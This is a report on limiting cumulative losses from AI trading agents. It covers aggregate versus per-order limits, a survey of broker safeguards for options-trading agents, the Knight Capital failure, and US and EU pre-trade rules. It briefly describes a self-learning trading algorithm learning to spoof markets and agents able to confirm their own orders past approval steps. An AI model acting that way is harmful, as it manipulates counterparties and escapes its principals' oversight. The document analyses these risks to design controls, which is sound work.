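# Bounding cumulative harm from AI agents in automated markets

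## What a check on each order covers, and what it leaves out

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a learned policy or a language model to choose and place orders in a market, with little or no human approval of each order. Such agents trade shares, options and cryptocurrencies, and similar programs buy goods for companies. An agent's principal is the person or firm that it acts for and that bears its losses. Most controls on these agents check one order at a time, but losses can add up over many orders, across many agents, and through prices that other agents react to. A long run of individually acceptable orders can therefore ruin a principal or disturb a whole market. Limiting these cumulative losses is an old problem in finance, but agents make it harder because they act fast and anyone can run many copies of the same one.

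### How an order meets a counterparty

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell, with the quantity at each price. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and 600 at $10.03. A trader who orders 100 shares buys them from the seller at $10.01, who becomes the counterparty. A trader who orders 1,000 shares uses up all three offers, pays $10.025 per share on average, and leaves only offers above $10.03 for the next buyer. The change in price that an order causes is its price impact. Other traders often add to it by raising their own prices, because they take a large purchase as a hint that the buyer has good news.

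Many of the offers in the book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices, here two cents a share. A market maker loses money when the person on the other side knows more, because it then buys just before the price falls or sells just before it rises. Better short-term forecasts reduce that danger, according to AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator, and let market makers quote closer prices and stay active in volatile periods. They have no general duty to stay, though, and when they withdraw, the same order moves the price further. (Some cryptocurrency markets do without an order book and use an automated market maker, a pool of two assets that quotes prices by a fixed formula.)

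A larger order moves the price further, but less than in proportion to its size. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) models price impact as rising with the square root of volume and then fading, with parameters fitted to more than 400 US stocks. Under the square-root rule, an order four times as large moves the price twice as far, so the total cost of that impact is about eight times as high. Traders therefore split large orders into pieces and spread them over time. They also do this to avoid detection, because, as AFM describes, an adaptive algorithm that detects a big buyer can buy first and sell to that buyer at a higher price. This ordinary good practice turns one large decision into hundreds of small orders, and a check on each order applies only to the pieces.

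### Fixed rules, learned policies and language models

Older trading programs follow rules that a person wrote. A common rule splits an order over the day in proportion to the volume its designers expect the market to trade. CFA Institute says these schedules are simple and easy to explain, but that once set, they continue even if prices are falling or buyers are disappearing.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns its rule by trial and error. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective, which is to find the policy π, a mapping from the state of the market to an action, that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗRₜ. Here Rₜ is the reward in period t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. In trading, the reward is typically the return divided by its volatility, which leads the agent to hold less when prices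 swing widely. The formula leaves out losses to anyone other than the principal unless the designer includes them.

Agents of this type can save their principals money. In the simulator built for *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation*, the better of two learned policies traded at 0.0213% worse than the market price when each order arrived, compared with 0.0523% for the volume-based schedule, over 4,900 orders worth $21 billion. The simulator's impact model reportedly explains only a little more than 2% of the variation in new data, so the saving in a real market could differ a good deal. In real markets, a Canadian bank's Aiden programs use deep reinforcement learning to execute clients' share orders, according to the Risk.net article *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*.

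Language-model agents are the newest of the three. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the system takes in prices and news, stores past experience, reasons about a decision, places the trade and adjusts to the outcome. Of the 185 studies it surveys, 80 tested a system that produced tradable actions and followed them through to a result, and only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs. Many such tests replay past prices, which cannot move in response to the agent's own orders, so these studies are weak evidence of how the agents affect a market.

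The Australian regulator ASIC estimated in 2025 that algorithms carry out about 85% of trading in listed shares, 94% in futures on the SPI 200 share index and 46% in three-year government bond futures. Trading desks at European investment institutions told Crisil Coalition Greenwich, a research firm, that they execute about 35% of their volume through algorithms. That figure excludes market makers and firms trading for their own account. Neither source separates fixed rules from learned policies, so these figures don't show how much of the trading each does.

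The evidence on that split is indirect, and the findings seem to conflict. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from ESMA, the European Union's markets supervisor, reports a survey of 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025. The firms listed 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. About 17% of the uses involved agents, mostly for internal work, and 5% ran without a human in the loop. But AFM, the Dutch regulator, found as early as 2023 that machine learning in algorithmic trading was widespread. The findings differ partly because ESMA counted uses rather than volume, and a single use at a large high-frequency firm may cover a very large number of orders. Only eight of ESMA's respondents were Dutch. Machine learning is also a broad term, which includes a price forecast fed into an otherwise fixed program. The regulators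 agree more about autonomous agents. AFM considers fully autonomous trading by them "not widespread", and the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports no adoption yet of a kind that would threaten the financial system.

Growth is faster among individual investors, some of whom can now connect a language model directly to a brokerage account. More than 150,000 customers of the American broker Robinhood had opened accounts for agents by early October, according to finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the 28.7 million funded customers Robinhood (2026) reported for the end of September. The agents use the broker's tools nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account, but this count does not separate orders from analysis. The American head of Moomoo, another broker,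 estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute about 20% of its volume by the end of 2026. This forecast comes from a company that sells the service. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* repeats a figure that agents use more than 30% of wallets on Polymarket, where people bet on events, but wallets vary widely in how much they trade. Language-model agents therefore probably account for a small share of trading in the large securities markets, but nobody has published a good measurement.

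### Per-action checks and aggregate limits

A per-action check approves or refuses a single order or transaction without considering the combined effect of earlier orders or other agents' actions. It works well for mistakes visible in the order itself, such as an extra zero in the quantity or a price far from the market price. European rules rely on such checks, among other controls. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) says pre-trade controls are meant to prevent erroneous orders and system malfunctions that could make a market disorderly.

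An aggregate limit caps the running total of exposure or loss across many orders, agents or firms. Exposure is the amount a principal could lose on positions and commitments already taken. If a broker only refuses orders above $1,000, an agent can still place a hundred orders of $1,000 and end up with $100,000 of one company's shares. With an aggregate limit of $20,000, the broker would refuse the twenty-first order, even though it is identical to the first twenty. Both per-order and aggregate limits can be pre-trade limits, which the broker, firm or exchange enforces before an order reaches the market.

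Requiring customers to have the money to pay for what they buy is a crude aggregate limit on a single account. It caps what the agent can hold at any moment but does little to limit losses from repeatedly buying and selling the same thing. A limit also covers only the activity in its enforcer's records. A broker can add up one customer's orders on its own books, but it can't see that customer's accounts elsewhere, or those of the many people who aren't its customers but whose agents hold the same position.

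### Accumulation over time

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error on any order, and that the errors are independent. The chance of getting through 1,000 orders without one is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An agent that places 50 orders a day reaches 1,000 orders in twenty trading days. If each order independently has a one in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error reaches 95% after 3,000 orders. Keeping that chance to 1% over 1,000 orders would require an error rate of about one in 100,000, and few principals will have tested an agent on enough orders to distinguish that rate from one in 10,000.

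The weak assumption is that errors are independent. A fault in a program tends to repeat, so real errors come in clusters, with longer stretches of none in between. The average number of errors over 1,000 orders stays at one, but the typical bad month gets much worse. A check on each order lowers the error rate only for the kinds of error it can recognise, whereas a cap on the running loss limits the damage from a cluster whatever the cause.

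Harm can also accumulate without any error. If each order costs 0.05% in spread and price impact, an agent that trades a $10,000 account back and forth pays about $5 per order, too little for any sensible check to reject. After two hundred such orders, it has lost about a tenth of the account.

The principal bears most of the harm on this route, though counterparties can suffer too. AFM gives the example of spoofing, where a trader places orders to create a false appearance of demand. A self-learning algorithm that has to sell may learn that it gets a higher price if it places buy orders first. Each order may be unremarkable alone, but together they cause buyers to pay an inflated price.

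### Accumulation across agents

Now take N agents, each with results that vary around their average with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two of them. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². This gives

Var(total) = N·σ²·(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If 50 agents each have a standard deviation of $10,000 and are independent, their combined result has a standard deviation of about $71,000, because most gains and losses cancel. A correlation of 0.1, which would be easy to overlook in a short record, raises it to about $172,000, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about $357,000. The variance of the total includes 50 variances and 2,450 covariances, so a small correlation between agents can matter more than careful control of each one. Inspecting the agents separately would not reveal the difference,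 because each agent's standard deviation is $10,000 in all three cases.

Similar agents have correlated results because they react to the same things. AFM warns that trading firms using similar models and data may respond to a distress signal simultaneously, and gives an example from April 2025. A false post on X, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. The S&P 500 index of American shares swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up within minutes, then lost the gain once the White House denied the story. The episode shows how strongly a shared trigger (one event or signal that makes many agents act the same way at once) can move a market. It is weaker evidence about AI, because human traders would also have had good reason to buy on the rumour.

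Who bears the loss depends on who owns the agents. If all 50 work for one firm, that firm faces the $357,000. If they work for 50 separate people, each faces the same $10,000 as before. The danger is then to counterparties and lenders, because many of their customers may be unable to pay on the same day.

### Accumulation through prices

Agents can also harm one another when none of them makes an error and no common signal sets them off. Suppose one agent sells a large holding, which uses up the best offers to buy and lowers the price. Other agents hold the same asset under instructions to cut their positions once it has lost a certain amount, and the fall causes some of them to sell. Their selling lowers the price again, which causes more agents to sell. Market makers, who have been buying throughout the fall, lower their offers or withdraw, so each new sale moves the price further than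 the last. The spiral dies out if each round of selling prompts a smaller one, a condition that formal models of learning traders make exact. Otherwise it continues until buyers arrive from outside or someone halts trading.

CNA's commentary describes a hypothetical case of the same thing in government debt. Thousands of agents built on similar language models downgrade a country after an ambiguous budget announcement, and yields jump, which leads other agents to sell. Its author is a hydrologist who built a trading platform as an experiment. The mechanism requires only sellers who respond to falling prices, so it could occur without language models or identical programs.

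The harm here falls on everyone who uses the market, including those who have never used an agent, such as a pension fund that has to sell that afternoon. Limits set for each principal do not bound this harm, because it can occur while every principal is well within its own limit. They can even make it worse. A loss limit that requires an agent to sell its whole position after losing a set amount protects the principal but adds another sell order to a falling market. A limit that only stops further buying avoids this, but leaves the principal holding the asset.

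### Measuring the total

An aggregate limit needs a measure of loss. The most familiar is value-at-risk, the loss that will not be exceeded with a stated probability over a stated period. A one-day value-at-risk of $100,000 at 95% means that the loss should be no more than $100,000 on 95 days in 100. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, so it reflects the size of the losses on the other five days, which value-at-risk leaves out.

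Adding up the value-at-risk of each agent can overstate or understate the value-at-risk of the group. Suppose two independent agents each have a 4% chance of losing $100,000 in a day and otherwise break even. At the 95% level, each has a value-at-risk of zero, because a loss occurs less than 5% of the time, so the sum is also zero. But the chance that at least one of them loses is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is $100,000. Expected shortfall is better for this purpose because the expected shortfall of a total never exceeds the sum of the parts. In this example, it is $80,000 for each agent and about $103,000 for the pair.

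For the 50 agents above, adding up the separate values-at-risk overstates the total risk instead. If their results follow a bell curve around zero, each agent has a value-at-risk of about $16,400, and the sum is $822,000. The value-at-risk of their combined results is about $116,000 if the agents are independent and $587,000 if their correlation is 0.5. A firm cannot calculate the total from the separate numbers without knowing how the agents' results are correlated, which is the hardest thing to estimate and the most likely to change in a crisis.

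Expected shortfall also has to be estimated from few days of data. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 5% comes to twelve or thirteen days, and an agent deployed less than a year ago has fewer. Both measures, when calculated from past prices, also leave out the price impact of the agents' own selling.

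## Options-trading agents at retail brokers

The simplest place for losses to build up is one person's brokerage account. An account that holds only shares bought with its own cash can lose no more than that cash. Options can lose more than the account holds, and several brokers now let customers' language-model agents trade them. In October, *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) provided the first measurement of the safeguards, scoring 26 systems by the controls they enforce and the worst loss their orders could cause.

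### Why the limit belongs to the whole position

A US share option is a contract on 100 shares. A call gives its buyer the right to buy the shares at a fixed price, the strike, until an expiry date, and a put gives the right to sell them. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller keeps the premium but has to trade at the strike if the buyer exercises the option, which traders call assignment. If the shares become worthless, the seller of a put loses the strike price less the premium. A call seller who doesn't own the shares has no maximum loss, because the share price can rise without limit.

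Sellers limit the danger by adding a second option, or leg. In Wang and Saxena's example, an agent sells a put with a strike of $100, buys another with a strike of $95, and collects $1 per share on balance. If the shares fall below $95, the agent has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so this put spread can lose at most

(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

Without the $95 put, the loss keeps growing until the share price reaches zero:

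(100 − 0 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

If the shares end at $80, the spread loses $400 and the unprotected put loses $1,900. (The $9,900 is slightly too high for a put sold alone, which would bring in more than $1.)

A per-action check can approve every order that takes an account from the first position to the second. If an agent later sells its $95 put, the order looks safer than most because it sells a single contract the account already owns, for cash. But the sale multiplies the maximum loss by about 25. The same thing happens if the broker sends the two legs separately and only the sale goes through. To catch either case, a check has to recalculate the worst outcome for everything the account would hold after the order.

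The spread's $400 limit on losses holds only until expiry. Suppose the shares close at $97 on the last day. The buyer of the $100 put exercises it, the account's $95 put expires worthless, and the account now owns $9,700 of shares with no put to limit further losses over the weekend. None of the 26 systems enforced a rule for this situation outside the language model.

Human traders have shown how large such losses can be. Wang and Saxena describe a fund that sold uncovered natural-gas options (options with no offsetting position). In 2018, after the gas price jumped 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might also owe their broker money.

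### How the measurement worked

Wang and Saxena ran six searches on GitHub and found 765 distinct projects, which a keyword filter cut to 468. They read those and kept 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or vetoes options decisions, or which give a model the tools to do so. Of the 215, 198 date from 2026, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single programming contest whose lead partner was the broker Alpaca. Three-quarters had no stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. Most are probably experiments, so their number is weak evidence of how much money agents control.

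The 26 systems that the researchers scored in depth are a more useful group. They include all eight of the brokers' own agent interfaces that the search found, which are the software that customers' agents use to read prices and send orders. They also include both academic systems and all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars. The other nine are less popular projects, chosen to cover unusual designs.

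For each system, Wang and Saxena looked for 18 safeguards in the code and documentation. A safeguard earned full credit if code, settings or the broker's policy enforced it outside the language model. It earned partial credit if it was only an instruction to the model, if the operator could leave it off, or if the agent could bypass it without help. They used a rule to determine the worst reachable loss from the positions a system permits. An agent that can only buy options can lose at most the premium. One that sells options backed by cash, shares or another option can lose up to the cost of assignment. If an agent can sell uncovered options, its loss counts as unbounded.

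Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders, and 17 can do so without a required human step. Thirteen can incur unbounded losses, and ten of those need no human approval. Ten systems enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model. Only four calculate the maximum loss and enforce a limit on it before opening a position, and all four already exclude uncovered selling. Of the 13 systems with unbounded loss, six have a partial version of this safeguard, such as an instruction to the model or an optional setting, and the other seven document no such safeguard.

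The count of ten systems with pre-trade limits overstates how well protected these systems are. Six of the ten are among the nine hand-picked projects, and only four of the other 15 systems that can place orders have such limits. The category also includes mandatory human approval, which three systems require, as well as caps on size, value or loss. A cap on size does little in options trading, because selling one uncovered call is a small order with no maximum loss.

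The most relevant of the 18 safeguards for cumulative losses is a portfolio-wide limit, such as a cap on total losses or on exposure to one company. Three systems enforce such a limit, and none is a broker's interface. The three have four stars in total, and two trade only with simulated money.

One of those two, alpaca-options-agent, shows that a careful design is feasible. Ordinary code screens each candidate trade before the language model sees it, and the model can only veto trades that pass. The program sends both legs of a spread as one order, so the broker cannot fill one without the other. It enforces eight of the 18 safeguards, as many as any system in the study, while no broker's interface enforces more than three.

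### What the brokers permit

A broker sets the worst case by choosing which positions to permit, and decides separately whether a person must approve each order. The eight interfaces combine these two choices differently. The table assumes each account has the highest permissions its broker offers.

| Interface | Must a person approve every order? | Can the agent sell uncovered options? | Worst reachable loss |
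|---|---|---|---|
| OKX | No | Yes | Unbounded |
| Public | No | Yes | Unbounded |
| Webull | No | Yes | Unbounded |
| tastytrade | No, the agent can confirm its own order | Yes | Unbounded |
| Interactive Brokers | Yes | Yes | Unbounded |
| TradeStation | Yes | Yes | Unbounded |
| Alpaca | No | No | Cost of assignment |
| Robinhood | No, the customer can waive approval | No | Cost of assignment |

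Alpaca has no confirmation step, but its brokerage rejects uncovered options even when a badly written agent tries to sell them. Wang and Saxena found open-source programs that never check whether a sale is covered, so the account they trade in determines whether their losses are bounded. Webull's software contains limits on order size and value, but its options code never uses them.

Assignment can still cause a large loss. An account that sells a $100 put for $1 and sets aside the cash to buy the shares can lose $9,900, the same as if the put were uncovered. The ban on uncovered selling ensures that the account already holds the money to cover the loss, so the customer cannot end up owing more.

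Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require human approval for every order, which slows an agent down, but a customer can still approve an order with no maximum loss. A spread missing its protective leg looks like a routine order that brings in a premium. Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker calculate the maximum loss itself and show it on the approval screen, through a channel that the agent doesn't control. This improvement seems easy to make, since brokers that already calculate the collateral for each position have the numbers they need.

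Robinhood takes a third approach by separating the money an agent can trade. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can read all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in one dedicated account. The money the customer deposits there works as an aggregate limit, as long as the account cannot borrow and the customer doesn't keep refilling it. Robinhood's documents are inconsistent about which positions are permitted, though. A support article describes agents that only buy options, while the order tool also accepts covered calls, cash-backed puts and spreads. Wang and Saxena based their score on the positions the tool accepts. If Robinhood enforces the article's restriction instead, the worst-case loss falls to the premium paid.

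Robinhood has changed its rules several times this year, each time giving agents more to do or making them accessible to more people. When it opened to agents in May, it supported only shares (Robinhood, 2026). In July it announced options trading by agents for all US customers. On 29 September it introduced agents inside its own app, so customers don't have to connect one from elsewhere (Robinhood, 2026). According to the product page, *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default, and agents that trade continuously or on a schedule are coming soon. The customer agreement lets the in-app agent act autonomously once the customer enables this, so human approval remains optional. Brokers revise their agent documentation monthly, according to Wang and Saxena, so anyone relying on the table should check the current terms.

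### How much the scores can show

The study measures what the documents and code allow, without running the agents. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss from an autonomous options agent. The study counts a safeguard as absent if a broker operates it but doesn't document it, and as present even if a user has switched it off.

The scores also describe the most permissive setting. FINRA, the body through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself, requires brokers to approve each customer for particular options activities, and many customers, and therefore their agents, will not be approved to sell uncovered options. "Thirteen can reach unbounded loss" therefore describes customers with the broadest approval, and the study doesn't estimate how many agent accounts have it. Approval is based on the customer's experience and finances, which are poor predictors of how the customer's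 software will behave. Wang and Saxena propose a separate permission level for agents that excludes uncovered selling. This would remove the possibility of unbounded loss from six of the eight broker interfaces without changing the agents.

One person scored the study's original systems, a language model helped to score the 13 added later, and no second person scored any of them independently. At least one score does not appear to follow the study's own rules. tastytrade gets full credit for a pre-trade limit, but the published evidence describes only a preview step that the agent can complete by itself, which should earn partial credit. The study also omits the proprietary trading desks of large firms. These weaknesses do not affect the broad finding that most of these brokers rely on the customer's permission level to limit the worst case, because that finding rests on a few plain facts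 about each interface.

### Fixed capital and a cap per market

Prediction markets offer a useful comparison because the organisers of one experiment let agents lose real money under strict limits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The agents made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days from 12 January. They could not borrow or move money between accounts, and the software rejected any trade that an account could not pay for, including fees. It also capped each agent's spending on any one market at 15% of the account's value.

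Under these rules, no agent could lose more than its $10,000. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8% each, for a total of about $14,400 out of $60,000. The 15% cap could not prevent this because it limits the size of each bet but not the cumulative loss. An agent that stakes 15% of its current balance on each of ten bets and loses them all has 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of its money left.

The cap also treated every market as separate. Seven positions at or near the limit can use up an account, and all seven may depend on the same thing. Weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. On 11 February, grok-4-20-checkpoint's account fell from $10,196 to $9,279 in under five and a half hours when several correlated positions settled against it together. Zhang and colleagues list correlation checks among their planned improvements.

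The experiment didn't include agents without limits, so it can't show how much the limits reduced losses. Results on a second exchange, Polymarket, suggest that the choice of market mattered a lot. The same six models lost an average of 1.1% there in four weeks under the same 15% cap, although one made no trades.

A running total of losses is fairly easy to keep for positions with a known maximum loss. A group of such positions can never lose more than the sum of their separate maximums, whereas value-at-risk figures can't be reliably added this way. Suppose a principal sets a loss budget of $2,000. The broker adds the losses already taken to the maximum losses on open positions, and refuses any order that would push the total above the budget. The agent can open five of the $400 spreads, and if all five lose the full $400, it has to stop. A cap on open positions alone would let it open five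 more the next week, and another five after that.

A budget that adds up each position's maximum loss needs no estimate of correlation, which is a big advantage when the agent is new. It can be too strict, because a put spread and a call spread on the same shares usually can't both reach their maximum loss. The total is correct only if the broker excludes uncovered selling and closes or covers positions before expiry. The budget protects only one account, so a firm with several agents needs a limit across all of them, either one for the whole firm or a loss budget that the agents share.

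### Many bounded accounts

Even if every broker adopted such a budget, N accounts that can each lose at most L could together lose N × L, and the rule does not limit N. If each of Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agent accounts held one $400 spread, about $60 million would be at risk, possibly on the same company and the same afternoon, not counting the effect of the agents' trading on prices.

None of the 18 safeguards in the options study limits the total across customers. Many accounts may well act alike, because few companies supply the models. Robinhood has made its in-app agents available to millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Of the 215 open-source projects, 102 mention Anthropic or its Claude models and 63 mention OpenAI or its GPT models.

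In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) repeatedly asked three language models whether they would buy, sell or hold in different market conditions, then simulated a market for one stock in which hundreds of agents followed the recorded answers. Each agent managed 300 shares, initially worth about $30,000, for one investor and made a decision every four minutes. The market had no options, and an investor could lose no more than the shares were worth.

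When an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, the price fell 9.2% with no agents present. The average fall was 17.3% with 400 agents and 23.7% with 800. The agents followed the answers of a DeepSeek model, which tended to favor selling after large falls if the account was already losing money. Although no account ever lost more than its own worst case, the investors in the run with 400 agents ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had held their shares.

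The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Agents that followed OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which didn't trade on price changes alone, added nothing to the fall. A mixture of three models deepened it to 12.8%. The simulated market was also thin, about as thin as that of a lightly traded stock, and a deeper market would need more agents to produce the same fall. But agents still deepened the fall, from 4.6% without them to 8.6% with 400, when Wang and Saxena doubled the buying by traders who step in when the price is too low.

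Limits on each account changed the outcome, but the effect depended on the type of limit. In one version, software outside the model capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The price fall returned to 9.2%, the same as with no agents. In another version, the software sold an agent's shares once it had lost 3%. These forced sales lowered the price and triggered more forced sales, and the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

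## Knight Capital and the rule on limits for a whole firm

A firm whose programs trade in many accounts needs a limit on their combined exposure that can stop orders. The American broker Knight Capital had position limits on 1 August 2012, but none could stop its orders. In about 45 minutes it built up billions of dollars of positions that no customer had asked for, and it eventually lost more than $460 million on them. The program responsible used no AI, but the case is relevant to AI trading agents because the program traded without human approval of each order, faster than staff could diagnose the fault, and in trades that averaged only about 100 shares. A limit on the firm's total exposure would have worked the same way if a learned policy, rather than a bug, had produced the orders.

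### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A Knight router called SMARS took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until each parent order was complete. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces what went wrong.

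The fault began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its order router's servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

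On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded this, but SMARS never received the information.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders, or about 1,500 trades per second. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. The loss was about 7% of the combined value of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

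Knight had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, engineers looked for the problem while the router kept trading. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

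### Why Knight's limits did not stop the orders

Knight's price check on parent orders capped how far from the market price the router could trade. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they arrived before the opening and were intended for the opening auction.

The more important limit was on Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The unwanted shares piled up there. The account had a gross position limit of $2 million, which counts purchases and short sales together. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, fast enough to pass the limit in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to order entry, and the router kept sending orders.

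Knight instead had a monitoring screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. It didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the large positions soon after the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected trades from several sources. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but there was no equivalent for the whole firm.

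If Knight had enforced the $2 million limit before each order and still lost 7% of the position, the loss would have been about $140,000. The limit would probably also have interrupted customers' legitimate orders, since SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, but that disruption would have been small compared with the $460 million Knight lost.

How a firm measures its total also matters. Knight's purchases and short sales largely offset each other, so a limit on its net position would have counted only about $350 million of the $6.65 billion at risk. The final loss was larger than the net position.

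### The Market Access Rule

Knight was already legally required to enforce a firm-wide limit. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and most of it applied from July 2011. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

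The rule requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The thresholds are aggregate limits for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block orders that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. They must act before an order reaches the market, because the SEC considered controls that act only afterwards inadequate.

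Suppose a firm runs five agents and limits each order to $50,000, each agent to $300,000 and the whole firm to $1 million. Each agent buys in orders of $40,000. After five orders each, the agents have placed 25 orders and committed $1 million. The next order is within the order limit, and it would bring the agent that sends it to $240,000, which is within the agent limit. But it would bring the firm's total to $1.04 million, so only the firm-wide check blocks it.

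The total also has to include orders that are still waiting for a seller. If F is the value of completed purchases, W the value of waiting orders, q the value of the new order and C the threshold, the firm should accept the order only if

F + W + q ≤ C.

Suppose only 15 of the 25 orders are complete when the next one arrives. A check that ignored outstanding orders would count only $600,000 and allow ten more, and the firm would own $1.4 million of shares once all 35 were complete. The SEC found that Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups also left out exposure from outstanding orders.

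The rule also requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of the limits, although it can assign control of some to a customer that is itself a registered broker. A customer's promise to limit its own software is therefore not enough. Wang and Saxena applied a similar standard to options-trading agents when they gave full credit only to safeguards enforced outside the language model.

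Finally, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's experience suggests that this requirement is weak. Its compliance staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally used test data to quote real prices. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others could make similar errors. The following March, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" for complying, although the rule requires certifying that the controls themselves comply.

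Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

The rule covers orders for shares, options and bonds on exchanges and similar venues, including orders from agents. But it protects the broker and the market more than the customer. If a customer's agent gradually loses all the money in an account that can't borrow, the broker's exposure may never come near a threshold.

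### European controls and what they say about AI

European rules ask for a wider set of controls. In the EU, they come from a directive called MiFID II and a regulation called RTS 6. ESMA explained how it interprets them in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding. Firms that trade by algorithm must have five controls before an order reaches the market:

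- a price collar, which refuses orders too far from the market price
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum volume for each order
- a limit on the number of messages sent
- a throttle on repeated executions of the same strategy

The limits on price, value and volume are per-action checks. The message limit and the throttle take earlier activity into account, but they count messages and executions instead of money. ESMA also expects firms to keep a running total of the value or volume of child orders and stop the algorithm from exceeding the parent order. This protects against the algorithm getting stuck in a loop, as happened at Knight.

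That check works less well for an agent that makes a new decision every few minutes. If the agent buys $40,000 of the same share 25 times, each purchase may be its own parent order, with no larger order to compare it with. The firm then needs a limit on the agent's total position.

Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change, and their systems should be able to handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. ESMA suggests retesting after a firm retrains a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This is a particular problem for agents that keep learning after deployment, because each update may be too small to trigger a test.

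Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically, so ESMA applies the general requirements to it. Firms should cover AI in their annual self-assessments and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. They should also consider the risks of signals from reinforcement learning or generative AI when setting their limits. A firm remains fully responsible for any algorithm it buys. The rules still apply when a human approves an agent's trades, because trading counts as algorithmic if a program chose the price, quantity or timing. Trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, but the list of such uses is subject to annual review.

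The demand for explanations may be hard to meet. The law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable. Limits on orders and positions avoid this problem because they work even if no one knows why the agent placed the order.

### Citigroup and the warnings a trader could skip

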